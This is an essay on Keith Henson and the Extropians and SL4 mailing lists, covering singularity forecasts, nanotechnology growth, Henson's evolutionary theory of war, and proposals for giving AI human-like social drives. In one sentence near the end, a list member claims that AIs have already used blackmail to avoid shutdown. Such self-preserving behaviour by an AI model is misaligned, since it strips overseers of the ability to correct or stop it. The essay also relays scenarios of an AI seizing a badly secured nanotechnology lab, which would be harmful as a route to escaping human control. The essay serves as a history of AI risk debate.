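# Keith Henson on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists: AI, the singularity and uploading

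## Who Keith Henson is, and what the two mailing lists were

Keith Henson, born in 1942, is an American electrical engineer who wrote about space colonies in the 1970s. He later wrote about cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope that future medicine can revive them), memes, and the evolutionary origins of human behaviour. He was also well known among the Extropians, a movement that favoured life extension, nanotechnology and enhanced minds and held much of its discussion on an email list. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young member of that list who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, started a second list, SL4, to discuss the singularity and AI. People on both lists argued about superhuman AI and what goals it would have before there was much academic literature on the subject.

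### An engineer among the space colonists

Henson graduated from the University of Arizona and then designed analog circuits for Burr-Brown Research in Tucson. By his own account, a later employer fired him in 1972 because he refused to certify a nuclear power plant module that fell short of its reliability specification. He then started a company, Analog Precision, which made computer interfaces and industrial controls. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *H. Keith Henson*, he had also become familiar with the system dynamics of Jay Forrester, who modelled factories, cities and economies as sets of feedback loops.

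In the mid-1970s, a rock-climbing partner introduced Henson to the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plans for large human settlements in space. Henson and his then wife, Carolyn Meinel, founded the L5 Society in 1975 to promote the idea. The work brought him together with Eric Drexler, who later made nanotechnology famous. They wrote a 1977 conference paper on building massive structures in space out of metal vapour and a 1979 one on cooling spacecraft with solid particles carried in a gas. Both papers led to patents. The two became friends, and according to IEEE.tv's *Keith Henson*, Drexler convinced him about cryonics in 1985. Henson signed up with the cryonics organisation Alcor, together with his second wife, Arel Lucas, and their two-year-old daughter.

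Henson began writing about memes at about the same time. The biologist Richard Dawkins had coined the word for ideas and behaviours that spread from person to person by imitation. Henson's first article on them, "Memes, L5 and the Religion of the Space Colonies", appeared in the L5 Society's newsletter in 1985, so he began with his own movement. Articles in *Analog* and *Whole Earth Review* followed in 1987. He coined "memeoid" for a person so taken over by an idea that their own survival stops mattering to them, and Dawkins adopted the word. In 1989 Henson and Lucas published a piece in the Extropian journal, *Extropy*, so his connection with the Extropians is older than their email list.

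From the mid-1990s Henson was in a long public fight with the Church of Scientology, which ended in a misdemeanour conviction in California and some years in Canada, where he sought asylum. His supporters called the trial unfair. During this fight he was asking why cults hold people so strongly, and in 2002 he published an evolutionary answer, "Sex, Drugs, and Cults". According to the Lifeboat Foundation biography, Eric S. Raymond, a chronicler of open-source software, read an early draft of Henson's work on the subject and credited it with influencing his own theory that programmers give code away for the esteem of their peers. Henson's later argument about what an AI should want also involves esteem and attention.

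### The Extropians list

The philosopher Max More edited *Extropy*, which first appeared in 1988, and co-founded the Extropy Institute, which ran the Extropians list. Harvey Newstrom, an early member, recalled that at first only paying members could join the list, and that they were not allowed to copy posts to anyone else. Yudkowsky (1999) quoted and answered Newstrom's message in *Re: Nextropians*. He referred to five years of posts before 1996, which would put the list's start around 1991.

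In July 1996 the list moved to a new server with an archive. More (1996) marked the move with *The Extropian Principles*, which set out five principles that members held in common "to various degrees": boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order meant a strong preference for free markets over central control. More allows for "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he also dismisses environmentalists' doomsday predictions and asks Extropians to surge ahead. Anyone who wanted to warn these readers about runaway technology was arguing against the general outlook of the movement's own statement of belief.

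*a double feature on the extropians* lists as prominent members Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. It also names Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, whose work on digital money came before Bitcoin. *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors, on subjects from Mars and cryonics to morality and politics. The index for August 2000 has 1,633 messages, more than fifty a day.

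In August 1996 Eugene Leitl, one of the more technical members, complained that technical discussion had vanished from the Extropians list. More (1996) replied in *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)* that topics came and went, with physics or genetics at one time and philosophy at another. More also said the list still had less noise and fewer nasty fights than its rival, the Transhuman list.

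### Singularity, uploading and nanotechnology

Members used a few terms without explaining them. The singularity is the expected point at which minds smarter than human ones drive change faster than people can follow or predict. In More's looser definition, it is a time when life is so different and changing so fast "that we cannot accurately foresee life beyond that horizon". He said only that "some of us" expected it. His definition does not depend on AI, so two people on the list could both say they expected a singularity and still disagree about what would cause it.

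Uploading means copying or moving a person's mind from the brain into a computer. In the paper *If Uploads Come First*, first published in *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) supposed that people learn to model small units of the brain before they learn to build human-level AI. Uploads would then be software, which is easy to copy, so Hanson expected them to multiply quickly and wages to fall, even as total wealth rose. He also thought Darwinian selection would again strongly shape human values, because the uploads that valued life even when it was hard would be the ones that spread.

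Henson, an engineer, had been thinking about copying people since 1987, when he founded the Far Edge Committee as a joke to plan a party on the other side of the Galaxy. Ed Regis tells the story in his book *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, in a passage that the Lifeboat Foundation page reprints. Regis quotes Henson's reasoning that the Galaxy has 100 to 200 billion stars, and that each would take a year or two to look over even with nanotechnology. One immortal tourist would need at least 100 billion years, by which time most of the sights would have burnt out. Many copies of the same tourist could see everything in time and meet afterwards to compare notes.

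Molecular nanotechnology is Drexler's proposal for machines that build things by placing molecules precisely, possibly including copies of themselves. It was very important in these discussions because it was supposed to repair frozen bodies, make computers vastly more powerful and make space travel cheap. More's reading list for Extropians included two books Drexler wrote alone and one he co-wrote. Most members had not yet heard of Drexler when Henson first worked with him.

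### How SL4 grew out of the Extropians list

Yudkowsky admired the Extropians list but was impatient with it. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), his April 1999 announcement of an offshoot, he called the Extropians list "as much as anything, the original parent" of the new group and described its members at their best as extremely intelligent people throwing off sparks of future shock. He also reported repeated complaints that there was too little talk of what to do now, that nobody talking had the resources to do anything, and that too many posts were poor.

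The Singularitarians list was the remedy. Its purpose was to get the singularity built "as fast as possible", and its rules were strict. Yudkowsky approved each member himself. Most posts were to be announcements of projects, businesses or resources. If someone published an article, a reader could respond and the author could reply, but the exchange had to end there. The charter excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a given future was desirable in principle, and directed people who wanted to discuss them back to the Extropians list.

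That left people who already knew the basics with nowhere to argue at length about superhuman AI, and SL4 gave them a place to do so. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000, about five months before the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a future technology is. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant recalls the idea behind the list, which was that most people cannot reason coherently about technology too many levels above what they already know, so those who can should have somewhere to talk. The participant writes that the biggest of the list's wild ideas was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

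A long message from October 2004 shows what discussion on the list was like. In *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, Michael Wilson (2004) answered at least eight people on consciousness, free will, the basis of morality, and whether anyone could escape a hostile AI by spaceship, which he thought impossible. When one of them raised the legal consequences of such technology, Wilson dismissed the question as "an SL3- topic", beneath the level of the list. He also wrote that evolution had built people to play social games rather than solve logic problems, and had done it badly, though one side effect was the conscious self that people value. Henson drew on the same evolutionary psychology but took a much more favourable view of what in human nature might be worth copying.

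The list's central project was Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed so that its goals stay good for humanity as it improves itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he set out to describe the design such a mind would need and to analyse how its psychology was likely to differ from a human one. He had already been arguing on the Extropians list that the two would differ. In September 2000 Michael Lorrey suggested there that a superintelligence made by humans would be a product of millions of years of evolution, and would grasp that it owed its existence to its creators. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, replied that evolution had shaped the makers, but that this was no reason to conclude that what they made would behave as they did. If he was right, an AI would not feel gratitude or wish to be liked unless somebody built those traits into it.

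Nanotechnology made the problem more urgent. Wilson pointed out that a programmer can use more computing power to make up for less understanding, by letting a program evolve through trial and error instead of designing it. Nanotechnological computers would keep reducing the understanding required, until a hopeful amateur could produce an unfriendly AI in a basement.

The two lists remained closely connected. In 2002 SL4 was holding live chats on a server borrowed from the Extropy Institute. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky thanked the institute for the server and warned that SL4 preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics. Wei Dai wrote for both lists. In June 2006 Yudkowsky (2006) sent a reply about AI risk, *Re: Two draft papers*, to SL4 and copied it to the Extropians' successor list and two others. An argument could begin on one list and continue on another, so the date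 and list of a post matter less than they would if the communities were separate. By 2011 SL4 was almost silent, and a member proposed closing it formally. LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had started in 2009, had roughly a thousand times its traffic.

### What survives, and where Henson appears in it

The public archive of the Extropians list begins on 25 July 1996, when the list moved to the new server. The earlier posts probably still existed that year but stayed private. More wrote in 1996 that he had almost all the archives himself, and wanted a volunteer to pick out good posts and ask their writers for permission to release them. Newstrom said in 1999 that the early days "were not archived", and Yudkowsky compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More's account is better evidence because he was president of the institute and was describing files he held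 himself.

There is a second gap between the 2002 end of the old archive and the 2003 start of the successor list, extropy-chat (also called ExI chat), on a different system. A member of both lists put the gap at about a year and a half. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* has Dai writing to the Extropians until 2003, which suggests that people went on posting during at least part of it. Extropy-chat continued after the Extropy Institute closed in 2006, and Allsop (2017), in *Theoretical Breakthrough?*, was still debating there whether digital computers feel. The two Extropian archives together hold about 256,000 messages. A mirror of SL4 survives, and the Internet Archive has a copy of the official site that runs to February 2009.

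Message headers are the natural way to date posts, but their dates can be wrong. The *Extropians* index for August 2000 lists a closing date in February 2036, presumably because a computer's clock was set wrong.

There is little firmly dated evidence for Henson. Henson (1997), *FYI:Re: incomprehensible changes?*, was written for sci.nanotech, a public newsgroup on nanotechnology. Leitl forwarded it to the Extropians on 8 April 1997, eight months after complaining about the lack of technical discussion. The message opens with an exchange between other people about whether a man of fifty-one would live long enough to benefit from the changes to come, and those lines could easily be mistaken for Henson's. The forwarding shows that his nanotechnology writing was of interest to the list, but not that he was posting there himself.

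By March 2001 Henson was well known on the Extropians list. In *A new page for the 2nd most famous extropian*, Robert Bradbury (2001) announced a web page collecting Henson's writings and ranked him by Google results behind Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, and ahead of More. Bradbury admitted that he had not filtered out namesakes, and he advised anyone who wanted similar fame to take on a religion or two. The ranking therefore measures Henson's notoriety, much of it from his conflict with Scientology, and is weak evidence of how often he wrote to the list. His posts could be counted from the monthly indexes, which can be sorted by author. Even less is known about his activity on SL4, including how many posts he made and when he made the first, but this is not evidence that he stayed away.

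## The singularity and the risks of runaway technology

Henson expected self-copying machines to transform the world, and he gave AI very little part in that change. In *MegaScale Engineering and Nanotechnology*, Henson (1989) described what people could do with such machines, from reversing old age to moving stars. He wrote the essay in 1987, in three parts, for his column in a space society's newsletter, and it appeared in full on the newsgroup sci.nanotech on 16 June 1989. The essay is nine years older than the public archive of the Extropians list and does not contain the word "singularity".

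### From self-copying machines to starships

Henson came to nanotechnology after being disappointed in his hopes for space colonization. He no longer believed that conventional rockets would take any significant number of people into space, and he thought a breakout into space by those means was probably well beyond his natural lifetime. He still lobbied against the treaties he blamed for holding back private launch companies, but he now looked mainly to what he called "the nanotechnology breakthrough" to open up space.

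The breakthrough would be the replicating assembler, a microscopic device able to build anything that atoms can form, including another assembler. Henson based his estimate of how fast assemblers could multiply on microbes, which can double in about 20 minutes in an industrial vat. He thought assemblers would have roughly the same size, complexity and speed. Even if planning, design and transport made growth 10,000 times slower, he calculated, there would still be "more than a doubling per year".

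Henson's figures give a doubling time of 20 minutes times 10,000, or about 139 days, which is 2.6 doublings a year. After ten years the stock of machines and goods would be about 80 million times larger. He put the doubling time of industry in rich countries at about 20 years, or 1.4 times growth in a decade, and the fastest doubling time for a human population at about 15 years, or 1.6 times growth in a decade. Wealth per person would therefore rise tens of millions of times. He left readers to calculate how many doublings would make one person's wealth equal to the world's annual product. For someone with $100,000, and a world product of about $20 trillion in 1989, the answer is about 28, which would take ten and a half years at his rate.

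Everything depends on the slowdown factor, and Henson gave no derivation for it.

| Slowdown compared with microbes | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (the essay's figure) | 139 days | about 80 million times |
| 100,000 | 3.8 years | about 6 times |
| 1,000,000 | 38 years | 1.2 times |

If he was wrong by a factor of ten, the result is a very fast boom, but if he was wrong by a factor of a hundred, assemblers would grow more slowly than ordinary industry already did. The comparison with microbes does show that molecular machines can copy themselves. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* explains that Drexler also started from the ribosome, a molecular machine in every living cell that already manufactures proteins in enormous numbers. But ribosomes make only proteins and microbes make only more microbes, so neither gives much idea of how quickly a machine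 that can build a house or a rocket would copy itself.

Henson admitted that growth would stop at resource limits, and he enjoyed imagining how people might reach them. He thought they would take so much carbon from the air for building material that carbon dioxide would run short, and public-spirited citizens might burn coal fields to keep plants growing. Within a few years of the breakthrough, people would drill the whole Earth down to the mantle on a one-millimetre grid to look for fossils and artefacts. He also thought a fleet of solar sails could use its gravity alone to pull the Earth away from a brightening Sun over 100 million years, and a hemisphere of sails over a star could turn the star into an engine.

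Henson's plan for touring the Galaxy, like his plan for getting rich, relied on repeated doubling. He started with 100 ships carrying 1,000 people each. He doubted that as many as 10,000 people in the world would board a starship, so he proposed recruiting crews for perhaps ten ships and copying them to fill the rest. At each stop the travellers would build more ships and make more copies of the crew. Each original ship and its descendants would need to double only about 30 times to reach a billion stars, because 2 to the power of 30 is roughly a billion. At half the speed of light, crossing the Galaxy would take 200,000 years. Henson recognised that a civilisation that did this would be visible from very far away. Since astronomers had seen nothing like it, he leaned towards the physicist Frank Tipler's view that no one else out there has advanced technology.

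### When it would come

Henson did not give a year for the breakthrough, but he predicted that starships would leave the solar system within a decade of it, "assuming we avoid the dangers". He came closest to a calendar date when he said that the repair of frozen patients would probably be possible "within a generation or two", which means between 2012 and 2037 if a generation is 25 years.

In a postscript, Henson explained why the wait might be shorter than readers of Drexler's *Engines of Creation* would expect. Programs could already simulate molecules of several thousand atoms, and home computers were getting faster. Roger Gregory, who worked on the Xanadu hypertext project, had predicted that molecular design software would soon be in the hands of "an army of unfunded hackers". One of them, wanting prestige or prize money, would eventually design a machine that could copy itself inside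 a simulation. Chemists would then have a target, and once they had worked out every step towards it, building the real machine would take months or at most a few years. The weak point of this estimate is that it leaves out the time needed to work out those steps.

In 1997 Henson still held the main expectation and still gave no year for it. In the message that Leitl forwarded to the Extropians, he said he had signed up for cryonics because he saw no point in being among the last people ever to die. This reason only makes sense if death from ageing is going to end soon. Robert Eachus, whom Henson was answering, supplied the only date in the message, giving 1 January 2001 as the day a person had to be alive "to catch the boat". Henson praised Eachus's understanding of the situation in general terms but did not endorse the date.

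Other members were more willing to give dates. In October 1997 Yudkowsky offered 2008 as the most probable year for the singularity, using what he called his oddest method yet. He estimated that between 1980 and 1995 the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2020, one year earlier for each year that passed. At that rate, the expected date would match the current year in 2008. Finney replied that, as far as he could see, the singularity always stayed 20 to 30 years in the future. By January 2002 Yudkowsky had widened his range to 2005–2020, with 2008–2015 more likely. Henson's vaguer forecast has held up better, though a forecast without a date is also much harder to get wrong.

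Henson and Yudkowsky also differed on how quickly technology would advance after the first assembler. An August 1999 post quotes Yudkowsky as expecting virtually everything Drexler had written about within a year, whereas Henson had allowed a decade for starships. They probably differed because Henson's essay has people doing the design work, with some help from machines, while Yudkowsky expected AI to do it.

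### Hanson's doubts and the debate of September 1998

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist most closely associated with the word "singularity", also put intelligence first. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence would cause the coming change. In Henson's essay, the assemblers come first and the intelligence follows. Henson looked forward to a memory implant that would help him recognise the 10,000 people who expected him to know them, and to a "thinking aid" that would let him design a starship in an afternoon. A person with such an aid could presumably also design better and better aids. Vinge's argument depends on this kind of loop, but Henson wrote about designing a starship instead.

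The Extropians debated Vinge's idea of the singularity from 6 to 19 September 1998, and Robin Hanson later published fifteen selected posts. None of these is by Keith Henson, though he may have written others that Hanson did not select. One post is a parody by Yudkowsky in the style of the King James Bible, in which "the watchers of memes" dismiss the singularity as another apocalypse meme. Henson was the list's best-known writer on memes, but the verse names nobody and would describe him poorly. He had ended his essay by wondering whether the nanotechnology memes would start a social movement, as the space colony meme had, and he plainly hoped they would.

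Hanson doubted that faster computers would bring explosive growth. He argued that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without speeding up progress much. Even if total computing power were what mattered, he thought, the economy might double every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind. He added that there had always been more new ideas than society could put to use.

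Hanson mainly criticized a calculation by Yudkowsky, which assumed that computers as able as human engineers would need two years to double the speed of computers. The faster machines would do the same work again in one year, then in six months, and so on, until the speed became infinite after four years in total. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without any matching change in how fast hardware improved, and that doubling the number of computer researchers next year would not halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, and that it left out nanotechnology and improvements in the quality of thought. He also claimed that with computing power equal to one brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years.

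Henson's argument avoids some of these objections. His doubling time stays fixed, so his growth is very steep but never infinite, and it does not depend on processor speed. Hanson's remark about unused ideas does apply, because the factor of 10,000 has to account for the time people need to plan, agree on and absorb changes. The debate never tested the nanotechnology route. When John Clark, another member, raised it, Hanson asked to keep to Vinge's version and offered to discuss the others in a few weeks. Hanson did complain that Drexler had "dramatic opinions" in private about how soon nanotechnology would arrive and had not, to his knowledge, defended them in public. Henson had published his reasons, though they were thin.

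Finney (1998), in *Singularity*, asked whether anyone can say anything about life after such a change. People often compared humans trying to understand posthumans with insects trying to understand humans. Finney pointed out that a butterfly treats people as large animals to avoid, and is usually right. So humans might correctly predict a few simple things about far greater minds. Henson's forecasts of energy, materials and travel times are simple in this way, unlike his forecast that the travellers would still want a party after 200,000 years.

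Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question of speed in a long blog debate in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. By then they were arguing mainly about how quickly an AI could improve itself.

### The dangers Henson saw, and the ones he left out

In 1987, Henson worried about dangers that people would choose. He wrote that at present the deepest parts of a personality change slowly, if at all, and questioned how much of the original person would survive once anyone could rewrite their own desires with trivial effort. He thought the results "could be as tragic as being modified by others". He also feared a nanotechnological "super dope" that would leave everyone happy but without ambition, or even the wish to eat. He called these "subtle dangers" and asked people to start thinking about them. In his later fiction, too, physical humans disappear peacefully.

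Henson did not discuss the unsubtle risks. The best known is grey goo, the fear that self-copying machines could get loose and turn living things into more machines. His growth figures make this easy to picture, since machines that can multiply for an owner can also multiply outside anyone's control. The army of hackers he described, racing for prestige to design a self-copying device, closely resembles the amateur in a basement who frightened Wilson on SL4 in 2004, but Henson presented the hackers purely as good news. He went straight from discussing the simulated design to discussing how the real device would be built, without saying who would control it.

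The Extropians argued about such risks on 28 November 1996, in a thread called "The All-Purpose Nanite". One member predicted that a ban on nanotechnology would fail because countries would carry on in secret, and that the technology would reach the public after perhaps "a small nanowar". Yudkowsky replied that secret research would make grey goo or a dictatorship armed with nanotechnology more likely. He also expected the technology to save lives, and counted six thousand deaths for every hour of delay. He therefore opposed both secrecy and delay, and could recommend only care.

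Fast AI came up in August 1999, when a member asked what people meant by "surviving" the singularity. Leitl described a sea of turmoil that humanity would have to cross. Yudkowsky disagreed, because he thought the singularity would be over before anyone had time to panic. He thought it would require a worldwide computer network, the code for a self-improving AI, and a nanotechnology laboratory with a badly secured internet connection. Presumably the AI would use the laboratory to build whatever it needed next.

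It is unclear whether Henson joined these exchanges, and neither of Yudkowsky's posts is a reply to him. Henson later wrote an evolutionary account of war, but in the essay he did not connect war with assemblers. He raised the question of danger from AI much later, in November 2025, when he forwarded Drexler (2025), *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, to the Extropians' successor list and asked how the human motives he had given an AI in one of his stories "could go wrong". He was asking about an AI's motives rather than the speed of its arrival.

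### Does the "nanoSanta" charge fit Henson?

On 31 August 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that many of them were naive technophiles who thought they could take "controlled sips from a tidal wave". He described a "nanoSanta tendency", in which people want a Mercedes and assume that nanotechnology, being powerful, will give them one. They do not ask what else it will bring, such as computers able to run AIs, uploading or a mass departure from Earth. If anyone mentions weapons, he said, they answer "active shields", meaning defensive nanomachines, as if the phrase were a magic cure. He had made a milder version of the complaint three years earlier in *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky 1996), an open letter to someone who had praised the technology in *Fortune*. The letter separated nanotechnology's "materialist Utopia" from the far more powerful prospect of enhancing intelligence.

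The 1999 post answered Finney, who had pointed out that many members did not believe in runaway AI at all. It does not mention Henson, whose essay was by then twelve years old, but the charge partly fits the essay.

Henson certainly expected presents. He wanted diamond teeth, a better memory and the wealth of a whole planet for anyone who wanted it. But he also considered consequences that Yudkowsky's typical offender had not imagined. He wrote about moving minds into faster hardware, the rights of "constructed personalities", and a human race split between those who wanted to change and those who did not. He expected changes that would make everything since the first flint tools "look tame". Much of the essay is about leaving Earth, though he thought few people would want to go.

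The criticism is justified with regard to weapons. Henson did not even propose active shields. He imagined a future in which everyone had the means to move planets, but never considered what would happen if two people with that power came into conflict.

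## What an AI should want, and Henson's case for human social drives

By the 2000s Henson had a theory of why people come into conflict. He thought natural selection had given them drives that suited small bands of hunter-gatherers, including a desire for status and a readiness for war when times look bad. His suggestion for AI fits this theory. An engineer who can choose what a mind wants could copy the sociable drives and leave out the murderous ones.

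### Attention, status and war

In his 2002 paper *Sex, Drugs, and Cults*, Henson tried to explain why cult memes get "a drug-like hold on people". He argued that social primates measure status by attention, and that attention feels good because it releases chemicals such as dopamine in the brain. On this account, a hunter who came home with meat would enjoy the tribe's attention and go out to hunt again. Addictive drugs produce the same reward without any attention, while cult members get it from the intense attention they give one another. They therefore stay even when membership is ruining the rest of their lives.

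Henson was posting about war on SL4 by March 2004, two years before he published his paper "Evolutionary Psychology, Memes and the Origin of War". According to the paper's abstract, as reproduced by the blogger coolbert (2016), population grows until resources run short or people expect them to. That prospect triggers a switch in human behaviour, and people begin to take up and spread hostile memes about their neighbours. The memes then lead the whole group to attack at the same time.

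Henson (2004), in *Evolutionary origin of wars*, distinguished war, in which one social group attacks another, from aggressiveness, which is much older. Chimpanzees also wage war, which he took as a sign, though not proof, that it dates back to the split between the human and chimpanzee lines. He thought war had helped genes spread only under certain conditions. In good times people did better by raising children than by fighting, so human brains are normally biased towards avoiding danger. In bad times something had to override that bias, and he proposed that xenophobic memes did so.

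Henson explained how selection could favour such a dangerous override using the biologist W. D. Hamilton's idea of inclusive fitness, which counts the copies of a gene in a person's relatives as well as in the person. Winning tribes usually killed the men of the losing side and took the young women, who carried copies of their dead relatives' genes. He quoted the Old Testament books of Numbers and Deuteronomy as records of the practice.

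To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a famine will kill half the tribe, men and women alike, and an attack on the neighbours has an even chance of success. If the tribe wins, everyone lives. If it loses, the men die, but the women survive among the winners and carry half of the tribe's genes. On average, war saves three-quarters of the genes and staying at home saves half, although a man's own chance of living is one half either way. In a good year, staying at home saves everyone, so war is the worse choice. Henson used this difference between a person's interests and those of the genes to explain why people think so badly in wartime.

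These sums are for the tribe as a whole. A man who hangs back does even better than the men who fight, so the theory also needs a way to deter shirking. The good opinion of the other men is an obvious candidate.

Henson's correspondent on SL4 asked how the theory could account for imperialism, where powerful nations start the wars. Henson argued that people respond to change rather than to absolute levels, just as warm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water. A gloomy outlook can therefore be enough to push people who have been doing well toward war. He cited James C. Davies's evidence that revolutions tend to follow a period of improvement that ends in a sharp reversal. This argument extends the theory to rich aggressors but makes it hard to refute, because a historian can find a gloomy outlook somewhere before almost any war.

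The subject came up again on extropy-chat in April 2009, when Henson accused list member BillK of "an appalling misunderstanding of evolution". Henson said that people who fought when fighting was a net loss to their genes mostly left no descendants. In *Really? and EP*, BillK (2009) joked about Henson's fondness for the theory that a few hundred years of shopping had made the English evolve into the people who started the Industrial Revolution. He then cited a model by Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman in which tribes that fight over territory and women become more warlike over time.

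Both men thought war had benefited the genes of those who fought. They differed over whether selection had produced a switch for war that is off in good times or a steady increase in aggression, though neither put it that way. If Henson was right, even the most peaceful people have the switch, and a faithful copy of their motives would include it. In the article BillK quoted, Lehmann did not think his model helped to explain wars between states. That is a problem for Henson too, since he applied a theory about tribes to modern nations.

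### What the clinic wants

Henson's short story "The Clinic Seed – Africa", published in the *Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* in 2007, gives his most definite answer to what an AI should want. Its main character is an AI that runs a medical clinic built by nanomachines in an African village. The AI's designers chose certain human traits for it, including the desire to be well regarded by its peers, both humans and other clinics. They also gave it a few limits that no human has.

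The clinic also has feelings. It is happy, even a little smug, to receive its own network address, and it names itself Suskulan, partly after Susan, who led the team responsible for its psychology. When it reports curing its first patient, other clinics and humans congratulate it. It enjoys serving the villagers. This closely resembles the loop in Henson's paper on cults, in which a person does something, gets attention for it, feels good and does it again.

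When Henson asked in November 2025 how this design could go wrong, he summed it up as "a few human motivations, mainly seeking the good opinion of humans and other AIs", and said it had seemed like a good idea. He was describing a choice he had made for a story, and he did not defend it step by step. For the idea to work outside fiction, four things would have to be true:

1. Designers can give an AI a motive of their choosing, and the AI will keep it as it becomes more intelligent.
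2. They can copy the wish for a good opinion without the harmful drives that evolved alongside it.
3. An AI with this wish will satisfy it by treating people well.
4. It will go on doing so when it is far more powerful than the people judging it.

### Giving an AI a motive that lasts

Some Extropians expected intelligence itself to change what a mind wants. In July 1998 a member called Dan C. suggested that humans might not even be able to understand a superintelligence's motives. Hanson replied that intelligence changes a creature's tactics much more than its purposes. To predict what future minds will want, he would look at which motives selection favours and which ones those minds inherit from their ancestors.

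This supports Henson up to a point. A clinic that starts out wanting people's good opinion should not lose that wish just by getting smarter. But Hanson added that smarter creatures might try to unify their inherited preferences under simpler principles, and nobody knows how doing so would change the clinic's mixture of human wishes and inhuman limits. Selection is also a problem, because Henson's clinics can copy themselves. If they did so freely, the motives that led to the most copies would become the most common, whatever the designers had intended.

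In September 2000, Yudkowsky argued that an AI would be friendly only if somebody built friendliness into it. Jon Reeves had asked on the Extropians list why an AI would want to be unfriendly, and had supposed that it would value diversity as most thinking beings do. Yudkowsky answered that it would need no hostile motive, because it might see no particular difference between humans and other matter and use them for spare parts. This is a weaker objection to Henson than it might seem, since his story meets Yudkowsky's condition: the clinic's designers chose its motives and built them in.

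Yudkowsky's (2006) chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* raises a harder problem for Henson. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because all humans have the same complicated mental machinery. In Yudkowsky's example, if an adaptation needed ten genes and each were present in only half the population, just one person in 1,024 would have the complete adaptation. Selection can therefore build complex machinery only from genes that nearly everyone has, and people stop noticing what everyone has. Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

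Wanting others' good opinion seems like a simple motive to humans. It probably depends on much else, such as discomfort at unearned praise and a preference for sincere admiration over forced admiration. A designer who built only the desire for good opinion would leave these out.

Henson had probably read this argument before his story appeared. In the draft of 31 August 2006, Yudkowsky thanks him and twelve other people for "comments, suggestions and criticisms". This is the strongest sign that the two men discussed AI directly, though the note does not include what Henson said. The thanks do not show that they agreed, since Yudkowsky also thanks Bill Hibbard, whose ideas he attacks in the chapter.

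Drexler's essay of November 2025, which Henson forwarded with his question, also treats motives as something designers can add or leave out. In evolution, an organism that fails to preserve itself leaves no descendants, so self-preservation comes first. AI developers select parameters, designs and training methods for how well they perform tasks, not for the survival of a particular system. Drexler concluded that AI does not get an organism's basic drives by default, although developers could build them in and an AI can pick up humanlike patterns from its training text. He preferred AI systems that carry out limited tasks while people choose among the plans. In his view, designers could avoid creating the problem that Henson's clinic would address.

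John Clark, replying to the forwarded essay, pointed out that AIs had already resorted to blackmail to avoid being turned off. He also argued that no intelligent being can have a permanent goal, because it would get stuck in an infinite loop, and claimed that Alan Turing had proved this. If Clark were right, an AI could give up wanting others' good opinion as easily as any other goal. But Turing proved that no general method can tell whether any given program will ever finish. A program can still abandon a hopeless task after a set time and keep its main goal. Allsop thought that an intelligent computer could work out by logic that being social is better than being lonely. Yudkowsky had asked Reeves to justify that kind of step 25 years earlier. Neither reply addressed Henson's question of how wanting others' good opinion could go wrong.

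### Copying one drive without the others

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher on extropy-chat, proposed a design similar to Henson's and argued that it would be safe. In *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, Loosemore (2011) argued that human motivation consists of several modules, some empathic and others selfish or aggressive, and that an AI built without the selfish and aggressive ones would be "an altruistic saint". A very large number of mutually reinforcing constraints would keep its motives stable, and it would want to preserve those motives if it redesigned itself. He thought random damage was about as likely to make it violent as to give a person a working third arm.

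Loosemore was describing a system he hoped to build. The stability he promised would also preserve mistakes, since an AI that started with slightly wrong motives would return to them just as reliably.

Henson's own work also casts doubt on whether the modules can be separated so cleanly. His warriors go off to "glory or death", and glory is the good opinion of one's own side. His cult members harm themselves for the attention of other members. So he gave the clinic a drive that he had elsewhere blamed for some of the worst things people do. If the villagers decided to attack their neighbours, an AI that wanted the villagers' good opinion would have a reason to help. The clinic is supposed to care about the opinion of humans in general, but the villagers are the humans it deals with every day.

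The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has sorted the drives more carefully. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that researchers already have a powerful AI that works on the same principles as the brain but is callous towards people. He asks what they should use instead as its reward function, the part of the program that determines which outcomes count as good for the AI. Byrnes describes four social rewards in humans. "Sympathy Reward" makes people glad when their friends are happy, and "Approval Reward" makes them glad when their friends think well of them. He would leave out the other two, which are the opposites of these for enemies and make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights.

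Byrnes also gives a better reason than Henson did for including the wish for approval. An AI with sympathy alone might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, because it would care only about how people felt. In humans, wanting approval develops into pride, a self-image to live up to and respect for what others want, and Byrnes thinks an AI needs something like this to hold it back. But he does not want an AI that seeks status, and by his own account status-seeking also grows out of Approval Reward. He also warns that the same drives might have different effects in a mind that did not grow up in a human body and culture.

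### Earning approval and manufacturing it

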